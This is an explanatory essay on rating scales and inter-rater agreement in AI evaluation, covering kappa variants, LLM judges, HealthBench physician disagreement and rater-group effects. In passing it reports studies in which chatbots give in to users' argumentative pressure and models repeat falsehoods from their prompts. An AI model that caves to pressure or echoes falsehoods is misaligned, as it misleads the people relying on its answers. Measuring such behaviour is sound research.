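Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most by far. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their original scores were so low. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. With two categories, the forecast becomes 25% and the score 0.0625, 156 times as high. A few questions like this can dominate an average. Their median losses were smaller but still large, at 55% for three categories and 142% for two.

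When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven equal categories, superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale, from 1.8% around even odds to 85.8% at the extremes. So the difference between 60% and 70% carried information, at least when good forecasters gave the numbers. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that using too few categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

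The objection still holds in a weaker form. For most forecasters, rounding to the official seven phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1%, so a percentage was barely better than a seven-level scale. This fits the evidence on rating scales, where the gains beyond seven options were also small. But Friedman and colleagues only simulated the use of words by rounding numerical forecasts, and they assumed that writer and reader share the same categories and midpoints. With readers like Kent's colleagues, real phrases would probably lose more accuracy.

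Overconfidence is a separate problem, since a percentage can be informative and still too extreme. Rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score across all forecasters, which suggests that some of those forecasts were overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines this bias among national security officials, using more than 60,000 estimates by nearly 2,000 people. A team can measure and correct overconfidence when it has numbers and outcomes, but this is much harder with only a label such as "highly likely".

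Many AI ratings, such as how offensive a joke is, can't be checked against an outcome the way an LLM judge's confidence that an answer is correct can. For these ratings, the tournament is only indirect evidence that fine distinctions are meaningful.

### What language models mean by "unlikely"

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared how models that are now old and 123 survey respondents interpreted phrases such as "likely". GPT-3.5's readings differed significantly from the human ones on 11 of 17 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. The differences were moderate for common words. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median, and its median for "almost certain" matched the human one. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts.

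Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a sample of measurements and asked it to choose a phrase describing how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range. It did better than random guessing, but it often kept the same phrase when the probability rose.

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what percentage each of eleven probability expressions meant, ten times per expression, and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly identical values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher percentages than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The models' scale was also more symmetrical, with "likely" and "unlikely" adding up to about 96%.

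If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may therefore infer a lower chance than the model would give as a number. This assumes that when models choose a word, they use it to mean the number they report when asked, so Petridis and colleagues tested both directions. They gave each model a number, asked for a word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four small models did worse than that. A project that uses a small model to assign verbal grades should run this test first.

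The newest models in the study are no longer the strongest available. The experiment also used isolated words, and context can change how a word is read. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when they treated the attached statement as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people.

Repeated answers from one model can also give a false impression of consensus. For most words, many of the stronger models gave almost the same number on every attempt. Asking one of them ten times therefore measures that model's consistency rather than how ten different readers would understand the word.

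### Four verdicts on a thousand claims

In a 2026 fact-checking exercise, five AI systems each classified the same 1,000 recent claims from users of a fact-checking platform as "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False". They had to give exactly one label per claim and no explanation. All five agreed on 328 claims, labelling 204 "True", 120 "False", four "Misleading" and none "Mostly True".

| Verdict | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with web search | GPT-5.4 | Sonar Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | All five agreed |
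|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 54% | 52% | 42% | 35% | 38% | 20.4% |
| Mostly True | 3% | 4% | 16% | 23% | 26% | 0% |
| Misleading | 3% | 9% | 12% | 16% | 19% | 0.4% |
| False | 40% | 35% | 30% | 26% | 17% | 12% |

In this panel, a middle label from Claude Opus 4.7 almost always came with disagreement. It gave one to about 450 claims, and at least one other system chose a different label for all but four of them. When it answered "True" or "False", the whole panel agreed about 59% of the time. This pattern does not necessarily mean that models use the middle labels because there is no shared view.

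Some systems rarely used the middle labels, which explains much, but not all, of the shortage of unanimous middle ratings. Five systems can't agree on a label more often than any one of them uses it. Gemini 3 Pro rated only about 3% of claims "Mostly True", so at most about 30 claims could have received that label unanimously. For "True" the limit was about 350. The panel reached 58% of the limit for "True", about 71% for "False", about 13% for "Misleading", and 0% for "Mostly True".

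Middle labels are also harder to agree on because they have a cut-off on both sides, so raters with nearly the same judgment can land on opposite sides of either one. Raters can also choose different labels because they put the cut-offs in different places. For example, Claude and Gemini might both consider a claim 80% accurate, but Gemini might call it "True" while Claude calls it "Mostly True". In about half of the 672 split claims (329), the labels were no more than one step apart, which would fit this explanation.

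It doesn't explain well the 211 claims that at least one system called "True" and another "False". Some of these disagreements may come from different evidence, since two of the systems could search the web and three couldn't. Others may come from ambiguous wording. One of the 211 claims was that the FDI World Dental Federation confirms that daily oral hygiene, including mouthwash, significantly reduces gum disease and tooth decay. A system could check whether the federation had confirmed this or whether mouthwash works, and the answers might differ.

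"Misleading" doesn't clearly belong between "Mostly True" and "False", because a claim can be accurate in every detail and still create a false impression. One system may have graded the claim's accuracy and another the impression it creates, in which case their labels aren't on the same scale.

The unanimous verdicts may also hide disagreement. Gemini labeled more than half of all claims "True", so that label probably covered some it judged only roughly right. The unanimous verdicts could also be wrong, and the exercise had no human verdicts to check them against. Each system labeled each claim only once, so the results can't show which labels would have changed on a second attempt.

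A rerun could ask each system for the probability that the claim is accurate, a separate rating of how misleading it is, and then the four-way verdict. If the systems gave similar numbers but different verdicts, the disagreement would come mostly from where they set the cutoffs between verdicts.

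## Checking whether agreement comes from the raters or the scale

In the fact-checking exercise, all five AI systems gave the same verdict on 328 of 1,000 claims. Chance explains little of this agreement. If each system had assigned its four labels at random, in the proportions it actually used, all five would have matched on about 18 claims. Chance accounts for far more agreement when there are only two raters and two or three labels, which is common in AI evaluation. For example, two people who each mark a random 90% of responses "safe" will agree on about 82% of responses.

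### Four ways to count a disagreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both raters. Cohen's kappa corrects it for luck. It comes from the same Cohen who calculated the cost of splitting scales:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. To find *E*, an analyst multiplies the rates at which the two raters use each label, then adds up the products. In *BAIT*, a set of news articles labelled for passages that exploit readers' biases, Fettach and De Bie (2026) explain *E* as the agreement two annotators would reach if each marked articles at random at their own rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

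Neither measure considers how far apart two labels are, so "fail" against "partial" counts as much as "fail" against "pass". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights are proportional to the number of steps between the two raters' labels, and quadratic weights to the square of that number. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 therefore counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2 with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights.

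Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it calculates the chance level from the pooled labels of all raters. It also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between labels. Nominal alpha treats all mismatches alike, and interval alpha squares the number of steps between the labels. Ordinal alpha counts two labels as further apart when more ratings fall between them. To interpret a result such as "alpha = 0.66", the reader needs to know which distance the paper used.

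### One set of ratings, three kappas

Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as fail, partial or pass.

| | Rater B: fail | Rater B: partial | Rater B: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fail | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Rater A: partial | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Rater A: pass | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Two raters agree on 60 of 100 responses. Both use "fail" for 25, "partial" for 40 and "pass" for 35, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.25² + 0.40² + 0.35² = 0.345. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.39.

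A colleague now decides that the report only needs two labels. There are two ways to get rid of "partial".

| Labels | Raw agreement | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, partial, pass | 60% | 34.5% | 0.39 |
| Fail against partial or pass | 90% | 62.5% | 0.73 |
| Fail or partial against pass | 70% | 54.5% | 0.34 |

The project can correctly report a kappa of 0.73 or 0.34 from the same judgments, depending on which two labels it merges. These raters mostly agree on what counts as a failure but often disagree on what deserves a full pass. The relevant number is 0.73 if the team wants to block failures, and 0.34 if it wants to release only full passes. Raw agreement rose in both cases because merging two labels can only remove disagreements.

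Weighted measures don't solve the problem. For the same table, kappa is 0.52 with linear weights and 0.66 with quadratic weights. Nominal alpha is 0.39, ordinal alpha is 0.64 and interval alpha is 0.66. The weighted values are higher because neither rater ever called a response "fail" when the other called it "pass". The linear kappa is an average of the two merged kappas, 0.73 and 0.34, weighted by the disagreement expected by chance at each cut-off. It is a fair summary of the whole scale, but it hides that the raters agree much more at one cut-off than at the other.

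### Does a middle grade add ambiguity?

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two-grade and three-grade scales on a real task. It used 2,593 criteria written by experts to test AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Nine people and three LLM judges graded the reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The two-grade version merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied".

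Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the human with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each grade. A grade's F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of that grade that match the human's, and recall, the share of the human's uses that the judge matches. Macro F1 was between 0.527 and 0.567 with three grades and between 0.717 and 0.760 with two. They concluded that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

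Random guessing also scores higher with two grades than with three. If a judge guesses at random but uses each grade as often as the humans do, its F1 for each grade equals that grade's share of the labels. The shares add up to 1, so their average, the macro F1, is about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two, however common each grade is.

Across the nine combinations of agent and judge, the average F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.730 with two grades. That is a rise from 32% to 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A judge that had stayed at 32% would have scored 0.66 with two grades, so the higher score for guessing accounts for about 11 of the 19 points and leaves about 7 unexplained.

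Even those 7 points are weak evidence that partial credit is ambiguous. In the invented example, kappa also rose after one merger, because the raters disagreed mostly at the other cut-off. A separate test that merges "partially satisfied" with "satisfied" would show whether judges and people have trouble with the whole middle grade or only with one of its cut-offs.

The claim about discriminative power has somewhat better support. The three agents ranked in the same order with or without partial credit, and the gap between the best and the worst was 11 points with it and 13 without. But three agents are too few to show that partial credit never helps separate systems.

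Sharma and colleagues also improved agreement without removing a grade from the scale, by adding short examples to the criteria. This raised F1 by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three grades and by 1.2 to 2.8 with two. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement. With two grades, F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

Merging rating categories can hide disagreement about how an answer failed. In a much smaller study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) altered an Italian language model's internal activity to try to stop it from repeating falsehoods from its prompts. Two people then sorted 25 of the resulting answers into five categories, such as "corrected", "partial" and "degraded". They agreed on 17 answers, and on 21 when answers were judged only on whether the model had corrected the falsehood. Four of their eight disagreements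 were therefore about the type of failure.

| Pair of annotators | Kappa, five categories | Kappa, two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.54 (0.45 in one passage) | 0.68 |
| A person and a language model | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The language model appears to agree with the human annotator more than a second person does when there are two categories, but less when there are five. Davide and Collovà explain that the model used only three of the five labels. Merging the categories raised its kappa and hid this pattern. They replaced the model with a person, although this lowered the two-category kappa. With 25 answers, changing a single label moves raw agreement by four points, so the differences in the table could easily be chance. The paper also gives two values for the human pair on five categories, both below 0.68.

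### When two labels are no easier than three

Using fewer labels doesn't always improve agreement. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) measured how often chatbots abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. Raters marked whether the chatbot had held its position, partly given in or fully given in. Two people who rated the same 30 items reached a kappa of 0.393 with these three labels and 0.395 with only "held" and "gave in".

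The merger changed so little because it removed only one of their ten disagreements. The other nine were about the main question, whether the chatbot had held its position or given in at least partly, so dropping the middle label couldn't resolve them. Thirty items are also very few, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.395 is wide, running from about 0.06 to 0.73 by the usual approximation.

Au and Noronha also compared one person with an LLM judge on 152 items and published the full cross-table.

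| | Judge: held | Judge: partly gave in | Judge: fully gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: held | 37 | 20 | 2 |
| Person: partly gave in | 10 | 47 | 10 |
| Person: fully gave in | 2 | 14 | 10 |

Kappa is 0.38 for the three labels, "held", "partly" and "fully". Merging "partly" with "fully" gives 77.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, the figures in the paper. Merging "partly" with "held" instead raises raw agreement to 81.6% but gives a kappa of only 0.31. Full surrender was rare, so two raters could agree most of the time by not reporting it.

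The paper's choice is defensible because its main question is whether a chatbot gives in at all. But the paper also reports the share of items on which the chatbot gave in fully, and the judge is much less reliable at identifying those. Of the 26 items that the person marked as giving in fully, the judge identified 10. Readers can work this out only because the paper includes the table.

### High agreement with a negative kappa

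Kappa can also be very low when raters usually agree. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had a language model summarise legal issues from Italian tax-court decisions. Two tax lawyers with PhDs scored 28 of the summaries from 1 to 5. Their scores for form were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11.

This happened because both experts gave almost every summary a 5, for average scores of 4.86 and 4.93. One gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and all their other scores were 5s. Two raters who give 5s this often should agree on 80.6% of summaries by chance, slightly more than these two did.

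This is the kappa paradox, in which one label dominates, chance agreement is close to raw agreement, and a few ratings decide the result. If the experts' 4s had overlapped on one summary, with the same totals, kappa would have been 0.26. With two overlaps, it would have been 0.63. Piccioli and colleagues therefore prefer Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to a dominant label and gave 0.98. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, reports the unweighted version, AC1, alongside kappa because responses meet most of its criteria most of the time.

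But the 0.98 is due in large part to the scale. AC2 with quadratic weights gives a one-point gap on a five-point scale about 94% of the credit for full agreement. It also counts the labels 1, 2 and 3, which neither expert used for form. The same ratings would have given 0.74 on a scale with only 4 and 5.

I therefore think the two coefficients measure different things. The experts agreed that the form of the summaries was good, and a high AC2 is a reasonable way to report that. The negative kappa reflects their disagreement about which summaries had weaker form, though six low scores are too few for a firm conclusion. The ratings also can't show whether the experts would agree on a bad summary, because the experts saw hardly any.

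Fettach and De Bie found the same effect with a yes/no label. Their two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 articles about whether the "bandwagon effect", an appeal to what many people believe, was present, but kappa was only 0.23. One annotator marked it in three articles and the other in four, so they marked only one article in common. Almost all the agreement came from the 44 articles that neither marked. A safety team looking for rare harmful responses can have the same problem, because raters can agree on most of the harmless responses and still disagree about which ones are harmful.

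Different label rates can also limit how high kappa can be. For "negativity bias", one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11, and kappa was 0.47. That is the highest value possible with those totals, so all 11 must be among the 24. Fettach and De Bie attribute the disagreement to a difference in threshold, and this overlap supports their explanation.

### Why "within one point" sounds better than it is

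Many papers report how often two raters are within one point of each other. This can be useful on a long scale, but on a short one it is hard to fail. If two raters pick labels at random, with equal chances for each, they land within one point this often:

| Number of labels | Within one point by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 7 | 39% |
| 10 | 28% |

Real raters favour some labels, which can push the chance level even higher. In the study by Au and Noronha, the person and the judge were within one point on 97.4% of items, but chance alone would have produced 89%, given how often each used the three labels. The tax lawyers were almost certain to agree within one point on the form of the summaries, because two raters who give only 4s and 5s are never more than one point apart.

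In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had two annotators rate each Korean chatbot answer on a five-point scale. The two ratings were identical or one point apart for 83.85% of answers and more than two points apart for 8.36%. Son and colleagues averaged the ratings that were at most one point apart and dropped the other answers. They suspected carelessness behind many of the large gaps, since some annotators had rated very quickly or taken unusually long.

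It makes sense to remove careless ratings, but removing every answer with a large gap between its ratings also removes any answers on which two careful people disagreed. This makes the task look more clear-cut than it was. A one-point gap also matters if one rating passes the answer and the other fails it.

### Physicians and pass/fail criteria

The largest case here comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which graders check chatbot answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. To test the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met certain criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer paired with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

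The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would still agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is only about 0.38. Even experts using pass/fail labels and written criteria did not agree strongly.

Strictness explains little of the variation in labels. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of it, and the choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise specific to each case, but this share also includes real differences in quality between answers, because their model has no separate term for them. The rate of split decisions suggests that these differences make up roughly a quarter of the 81.8%.

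Physicians mostly disagreed about borderline answers. They split on 38.5% of cases where the answer had a pass rate below one half, but on only 1.9% where the pass rate was above 94%. This fits the model in which a small difference in judgment matters only near a cut-off. But part of the pattern is automatic, since an answer can only have a very high pass rate if nearly everyone passed it. When Borgohain and Mariathas left the case being examined out of the pass rate, the relation between pass rate and disagreement was much weaker but still clear.

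Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of physicians disagreeing to about 2.5 times those for clear cases, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This is encouraging, because a team can add context to a question more easily than it can resolve a medical controversy. But the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions alone probably won't bring physicians close to full agreement.

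Model graders do about as well as physicians on this test. In *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored a macro F1 of 0.672 against colleagues who had judged the same case, and the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698. Matching physicians is a fairly low standard here, because guessing scores about 0.50 and the physicians were only about a third of the way from there to perfect agreement.

OpenAI has since released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, based on physicians' conversations with ChatGPT. Three or more physicians write and revise the criteria for each example over three phases. According to *MDIA* (2026), the benchmark keeps 525 of 15,079 initial conversations, and answers written by physicians score 0.437 out of 1. The revisions may well make the criteria clearer, which would raise agreement for a good reason. They may also settle disagreements within the group that remain among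 other physicians. The final score can't separate these two effects, so checking its reliability still requires independent judgments of the same answers.

### What to report

A single coefficient can't show whether agreement comes from the raters or the scale. Three additions make this much easier to check, and none requires new ratings.

1. The full cross-table. For two raters and three labels, this is nine numbers. It shows which labels each rater used, where they disagreed, and what would happen under any merger. With more raters, a project can publish one table per pair.

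2. Agreement at every cut-off. A five-point scale has four cut-offs, so this means four yes/no comparisons. Each needs the raw agreement, kappa with a confidence interval, and the share of items that each rater placed above the cut-off.

3. The spread for each item. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 3 and 5. A project should report how many items had a gap of zero, one, two or more points, and keep the widely split items in the data with a flag. This also lets others test an LLM judge separately on items where people agreed and items where they didn't.

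## Telling real disagreement from noise and from different uses of the scale

A finer scale makes raters look further apart than a coarse one. Two people who both mark a response "unsafe" may score it 62 and 81 out of 100. They may judge the response differently or use the scale differently, or the 19-point gap may be no bigger than the change in either person's score if they rated it again. The spread of scores shows where raters might disagree, but a project needs other evidence to explain the spread.

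### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings by the same person show how much of the disagreement between people is noise. Suppose people change 15% of their own pass/fail labels when they see the same items a few weeks later. Two people with identical views would then disagree on about 15% of items. If different people disagree on 25%, roughly ten percentage points come from differences between people.

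With numeric scores, the analyst can subtract variances (squared standard deviations), because variances from independent causes add up. In an invented example, many people score the same set of responses from 0 to 100, and the analyst looks at one response.

| Source of spread | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All scores for this response | 20 | 400 |
| Noise, estimated from repeat ratings | 10 | 100 |
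| General strictness, estimated from each rater's average over the whole set | 12 | 144 |
| Left over | 12.5 | 156 |

Only 39% of the variance remains that could be disagreement about this particular response. Even that can include errors, because a rater who misread the instructions will probably misread them again, so the mistake will look like a stable opinion.

### Correcting for each rater's habits

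A common correction turns each rating into a z-score:

*z* = (rating − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

Z-scores correct for different uses of the scale by measuring each rating against that rater's own average and standard deviation. On a harmfulness scale, a 45 from a rater with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10 has a z-score of 1.5, and so does a 90 from a rater with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The correction requires that raters have seen comparable items, since a high average may just mean that a rater got more harmful responses. It also removes real differences in outlook, such as when a rater sincerely finds every response more harmful than others do.

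For short scales, *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each rater gives each label when the true level is "incorrect", "partial" or "correct". It starts from the majority vote, estimates each rater's habits from it, uses those habits to re-estimate each item's true level, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose half of all responses are bad. A strict rater fails 95% of the bad responses and 40% of the good ones, while a typical rater fails 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. If the strict rater fails a response, there is a 70% chance that it is bad (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40)). If the typical rater fails it, the chance is 90%. A system's score is the average of these probabilities across its responses, so a close vote doesn't have to be rounded to a full pass or fail.

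The method helped most where people disagreed a lot. Bonagiri and colleagues tested how stable each method's ranking stayed when they left out some annotators at random. On chatbot answers from MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, their method gave the most stable ranking of six models. On two datasets with more agreement, every method gave a perfectly stable ranking, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. Majority voting was slightly more stable on a small medical dataset.

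But a stable ranking doesn't show that the correction removed only noise. The method assumes that each item has one true level, so it counts a consistent minority view toward the rater's error rate. That makes it a poor starting point for finding out whether a disagreement is real. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that misapplying it could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

### One cluster of opinions or two

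Ratings of an item usually form one cluster when raters share a judgment and differ only by noise, but they can form two when raters interpret the item in two ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for such splits in natural language inference, a task in which raters assume one sentence is true and judge how likely a second sentence is to be true. If a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is certainly outside, but her hair may or may not be brown.

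Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. The workers used a slider from "definitely not true" (−50) to "definitely true" (50), without seeing the numbers. The researchers removed 14 workers whose answers correlated poorly with other people's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings, then converted the remaining ratings to z-scores. The final data had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

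For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one a single bell curve and the other a model that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten set aside. A flexible model can find two clusters in almost any small sample, but clusters that arose by chance shouldn't help predict new ratings.

One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of them a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and using the extra curves usually improved predictions of the new ratings. For example, people disagreed over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Collecting more ratings and averaging them wouldn't resolve such a disagreement, and the average might describe a view that few people hold.

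One objection is that people fill in missing context differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 300 pairs of words, which they showed alone, in sentences, and with a full paragraph before the second sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people broadly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a passage about boating on a particular canal, one group decided it ruled out picnicking and a smaller group stayed neutral.

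Fatigue from reading longer texts could also increase the variance without any difference in interpretation, but it should produce scattered answers, not two clusters. The advantage of the multi-curve model roughly doubled from words to sentences (0.11 to 0.21) and then stayed about the same for paragraphs (0.22). This is good evidence that the context added by sentences creates new splits, but weak evidence that the further context in paragraphs does. In HealthBench, by contrast, physicians disagreed less when questions weren't missing context, so the effect probably depends on whether the added text answers open questions or raises new ones.

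Some of the splits into two clusters may also come from how people read the slider. People were asked how likely the second sentence was, but the slider's midpoint stood for "consistent with the first sentence but not necessarily true". Two people who both see a 10% chance could reasonably answer differently, one near the left end because the statement is unlikely and the other near the middle because it is possible. Z-scores don't reliably remove this difference, because it affects some items more than others.

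### An index for opposing camps

Few projects can afford 39 ratings per item, and with about five, standard tests for two clusters are unreliable. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose a simpler measure, the Opposition Index:

index = 2 × min(*L*, *H*) × (1 − *M*)

*L*, *M* and *H* are the shares of raters who chose a low, middle or high label. On a scale from 0 to 4, 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high. The index is 0 if either end has no ratings, and 1 if half the raters chose each end. The table compares the index with the variance for invented sets of five ratings.

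| Ratings | Variance | Opposition Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The index is better than the variance at distinguishing a lone outlier from two groups. But it gives a mild split the same value as an extreme one, and it gives 0.64 to ratings spread evenly across the scale, which don't form two groups. It is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose everyone thinks a comment is harmless, but each rater has a 5% chance of clicking the wrong end of the scale. With five raters, about 23% of such comments will get at least one high rating and therefore an index of 0.40 or more. A high index is a good reason to collect more ratings, but it doesn't prove that raters hold opposing views.

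Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict the index from the text alone, using three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The models could distinguish items without opposition from moderately divided ones, but they predicted only about 0.4 for the most divided items, whose true index was near 1. Such items were rare in the training data, some of the high values were probably noise, and a text doesn't show who will rate it. A project could use these predictions to decide which items need more raters, but they would underestimate disagreement on the most divided items.

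### Asking for reasons

Written explanations can show whether people who chose the same label meant the same thing by it. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 12,600 judgments of answers, most written by language models, to questions about news articles. Five crowdworkers rated how complete each answer was, choosing from "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all". They also listed the missing sentences and explained their choice.

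Workers' agreement on labels often didn't match their agreement on reasons. For one answer, some workers chose "missing minor" and others "missing major", although several of them pointed to the same omission. In another case, two workers chose "missing major" but had different omissions in mind.

Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label, the list of missing sentences and the explanation, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The scoring guide deducted 5 to 30 points for missing details and at least 40 for a missing major part. They rescaled only the two middle labels, because explanations for the extreme ones rarely contained more detail. Three experts then scored 145 of the judgments with the same guide. The table shows how well each method ordered judgments *within* a label (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation) and how many points its scores were from the experts'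 average.

| Method | Tau, "missing minor" | Tau, "missing major" | Error, "missing minor" | Error, "missing major" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the guide | 0.45 | 0.20 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 without the guide | 0.05 | 0.06 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| 16 points off per missing sentence | 0.49 | 0.35 | 12.5 | 25.4 |
| A fixed score for each label (70 and 30) | none | none | 15.1 | 12.8 |

For "missing minor", the method recovers some detail that the label had dropped. GPT-4 came fairly close to the experts' correlations with each other, which were 0.51 to 0.62. There is little evidence that the method recovers any detail for "missing major". The experts barely agreed with each other on that label, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.25, and giving every judgment a 30 produced a smaller error than GPT-4 did. For both labels, counting the missing sentences ordered the judgments slightly better than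 GPT-4 did.

Some differences between the rescaled scores may come from the model rather than from the workers' opinions. The model gives every explanation a number, so two workers with the same opinion may get a 40 and a 55 because one of them wrote more forcefully. The expert scores can't rule this out, because the experts also read the explanations and might react to the same wording. Agreement between workers can't rule it out either, since it barely changed after rescaling (0.33 before and 0.32 after).

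A project that uses a model to score workers' written reasons could check those scores by asking some workers for their own score from 0 to 100 before they write. If the model's scores don't follow the workers' scores among ratings with the same label, the extra detail doesn't reflect the workers' judgments. The project could also have the model score several paraphrases of the same reason to see how much the wording alone changes the score.

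### Do a group's scores follow severity?

When groups of raters differ, averages can't show whether a group sees harm differently or just uses the scale differently. Mishra and colleagues use a safe/unsafe reference to ask two narrower questions about each group: whether a higher score from the group means an item is more likely to be unsafe, and whether the group scores unsafe items higher than safe ones.

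Suppose the reference marks as unsafe 5% of the items that a group scored 0, 30% of those it scored 1, 30% of those it scored 2, 31% of those it scored 3, and 90% of those it scored 4. The group separates the extremes well, but whether it scores an item 1, 2 or 3 makes almost no difference to how likely the reference is to mark that item unsafe. The first measure, monotonic precision area, increases with each rise in these percentages from one score to the next and decreases with each fall. The second, weighted recall area, is roughly the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one.

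Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images, grouping people by their combination of ethnicity, age and gender. The results depended on who supplied the reference.

| Reference | Groups with the lowest results | Telling unsafe from safe |
|---|---|---|
| Experts following written guidelines | Latinx and East Asian groups, on whether higher scores meant higher severity | About as good as other groups |
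| The other crowd raters | Black groups, on whether higher scores meant higher severity | Also the lowest |

East Asian raters as a whole showed much the same pattern as the invented group, with no consistent gain between scores of 1 and 3 when experts supplied the reference. They may use the middle of the scale loosely, or they may judge moderate harm differently from the guidelines.

The result for Black raters is easier to interpret. If they had been using the scale carelessly, their values should have been low against the experts as well as the crowd, but they were not among the lowest groups against the experts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may miss harms that historically marginalised groups notice and the expert guidelines cover. A low value against the crowd may therefore be due as much to the crowd's ratings as to the group's.

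On a second dataset, of toxic comments, scores from LGBTQ+ groups and from people for whom religion was important followed the crowd's view of severity less closely. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results, possibly because they knew the slang. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups and recommend reading the items where a group differs. This is sensible because removing people who disagree with the crowd would raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

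### How many raters it takes to see a split

None of these methods can find a disagreement if everyone who disagrees is missing from the sample. If a share *q* of people would call an item unsafe, the chance that *n* randomly chosen raters all give it the same label is

(1 − *q*)^*n* + *q*^*n*

| Share who would say "unsafe" | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
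| 10% | 82% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

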